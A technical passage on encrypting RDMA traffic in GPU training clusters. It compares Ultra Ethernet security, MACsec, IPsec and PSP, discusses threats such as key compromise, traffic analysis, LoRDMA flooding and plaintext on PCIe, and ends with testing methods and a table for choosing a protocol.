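**A compromised group member** can undermine a whole Ultra Ethernet secure domain, because every member has the domain key. An attacker who extracts the key from one card can derive the other senders' keys, read their traffic and impersonate them. They can also decrypt traffic recorded earlier under the same key. Xia and colleagues give a similar warning about root keys. An operator can limit the damage by giving each job its own domain and replacing the key whenever a member leaves.

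An attacker with root on a server doesn't need to steal a key, because the server's RNIC will encrypt and authenticate the attacker's requests like any others. The receiving card can verify which machine sent a request, but not whether an intruder controls that machine. Protection domains, memory windows and short registrations are still necessary to limit what an authenticated machine can reach.

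**Traffic patterns** stay visible despite encryption. In our batch, each token takes 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes, which fill exactly two packets. An observer who knows the model can count 32,768 encrypted packets, divide by two and conclude that the batch holds 16,384 tokens. When the model generates answers, it normally produces one token per sequence at each step, so the same count could reveal how many requests the service is handling. Padding every transfer to a fixed size would hide these counts but waste bandwidth.

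Flooding also works against encrypted networks. *LoRDMA* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) studies an attack that sends short bursts of otherwise ordinary traffic. RoCE networks usually avoid packet loss by having a switch with a full queue signal its neighbours to pause. The pauses spread backwards, and the congestion control wrongly treats the resulting queues as ordinary congestion and slows other connections, including some that share no link with the bursts. These connections lose speed within microseconds but recover it slowly.

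On a cloud RDMA cluster, the attack reduced the performance of NVIDIA's GPU communication tests by 18.23% to 56.12%. In simulations, attackers controlling about 2% of the machines slowed nearly all connections. Encryption does not stop the attack because the packets are valid. Ultra Ethernet can run without the pause mechanism, which should prevent this form of the attack, but nobody has shown how well it resists a version designed for it.

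**Plaintext on PCIe** is the most important gap for confidential computing. In all the protocols above, encryption ends at the network card. The receiving RNIC decrypts our batch and sends it over PCIe to the GPU in plaintext, so someone with a probe on the link can record it, as in the Hermes attack on GPU traffic. In Inavolu and Hasan's design, the data also crosses PCIe in plaintext on the sending side, because the DPU does the encryption. A compromised RNIC can also read everything, since it holds both the keys and the decrypted data.

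Hoefler and colleagues acknowledge that Ultra Ethernet's security layer does not extend to host memory, and they intend it to work alongside TDISP. For a direct transfer between the RNIC and the GPU, the customer would have to verify both devices, and the hardware would have to encrypt every PCIe link between them. The alternative is to encrypt the data before it reaches the RNIC and decrypt it only inside the receiving confidential machine. The RNIC and the PCIe link then carry only encrypted data, but forged requests can still reach the shared buffers unless the RNIC also authenticates them.

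### Checking that the traffic is encrypted

Because RDMA bypasses the kernel, the kernel's IPsec settings don't show whether the network card encrypts anything. A better test is to send a buffer filled with a known pattern over RDMA and capture the packets in transit. If the pattern appears in the capture, the traffic isn't encrypted. With MACsec, however, a capture taken inside a switch will show plaintext even when the traffic on the cables is encrypted.

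This test covers only secrecy. On a test network, the operator should also change one byte of a captured packet and send it, then resend an unchanged packet. Neither packet should change the receiving memory. Ultra Ethernet has error counters that may indicate attacks, and the operator can also check that they rise during the test.

### Choosing a protocol

On a cluster with one owner, the main question is whether outsiders can reach the cables or switches. MACsec is enough if the owner trusts the switches, and it works with existing RoCE programs. In a shared cloud, each customer needs separate keys, so protecting traffic per connection or per job works better than protecting it per link or per host.

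Confidential training has the strictest requirement, because the provider must not hold the keys. A provider that runs the management service of an Ultra Ethernet domain can read all the domain's traffic, so the customer has to run that service inside a confidential virtual machine. Customers without a tested TDISP path have to encrypt traffic in the virtual machine, which requires extra copies through staging buffers.

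| Situation | Protection to choose | Who should control the keys | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-owner cluster | MACsec on links that outsiders could reach; Ultra Ethernet security with one domain per job if the switches aren't trusted | The owner | With MACsec, all data inside the switches; in both cases, plaintext on PCIe |
| Shared cloud | PSP, if the cards support it for RDMA, or Ultra Ethernet security with a separate domain for each customer's job; otherwise IPsec, with a virtual RNIC and address for each customer | The provider, with separate keys for each customer | Everything to the provider; traffic patterns and flooding by other customers |
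| Confidential training, with TDISP for both RNIC and GPU | Ultra Ethernet security or IPsec on the network, and IDE on PCIe | The customer's confidential virtual machines and the verified RNICs | Traffic patterns and interruptions by the provider; all data if a verified device is compromised |
| Confidential training, without TDISP | Encryption inside the confidential virtual machine before data reaches the RNIC, plus authenticated RDMA where available | The customer's confidential virtual machines | Traffic patterns and interruptions by the provider; transfers are much slower |
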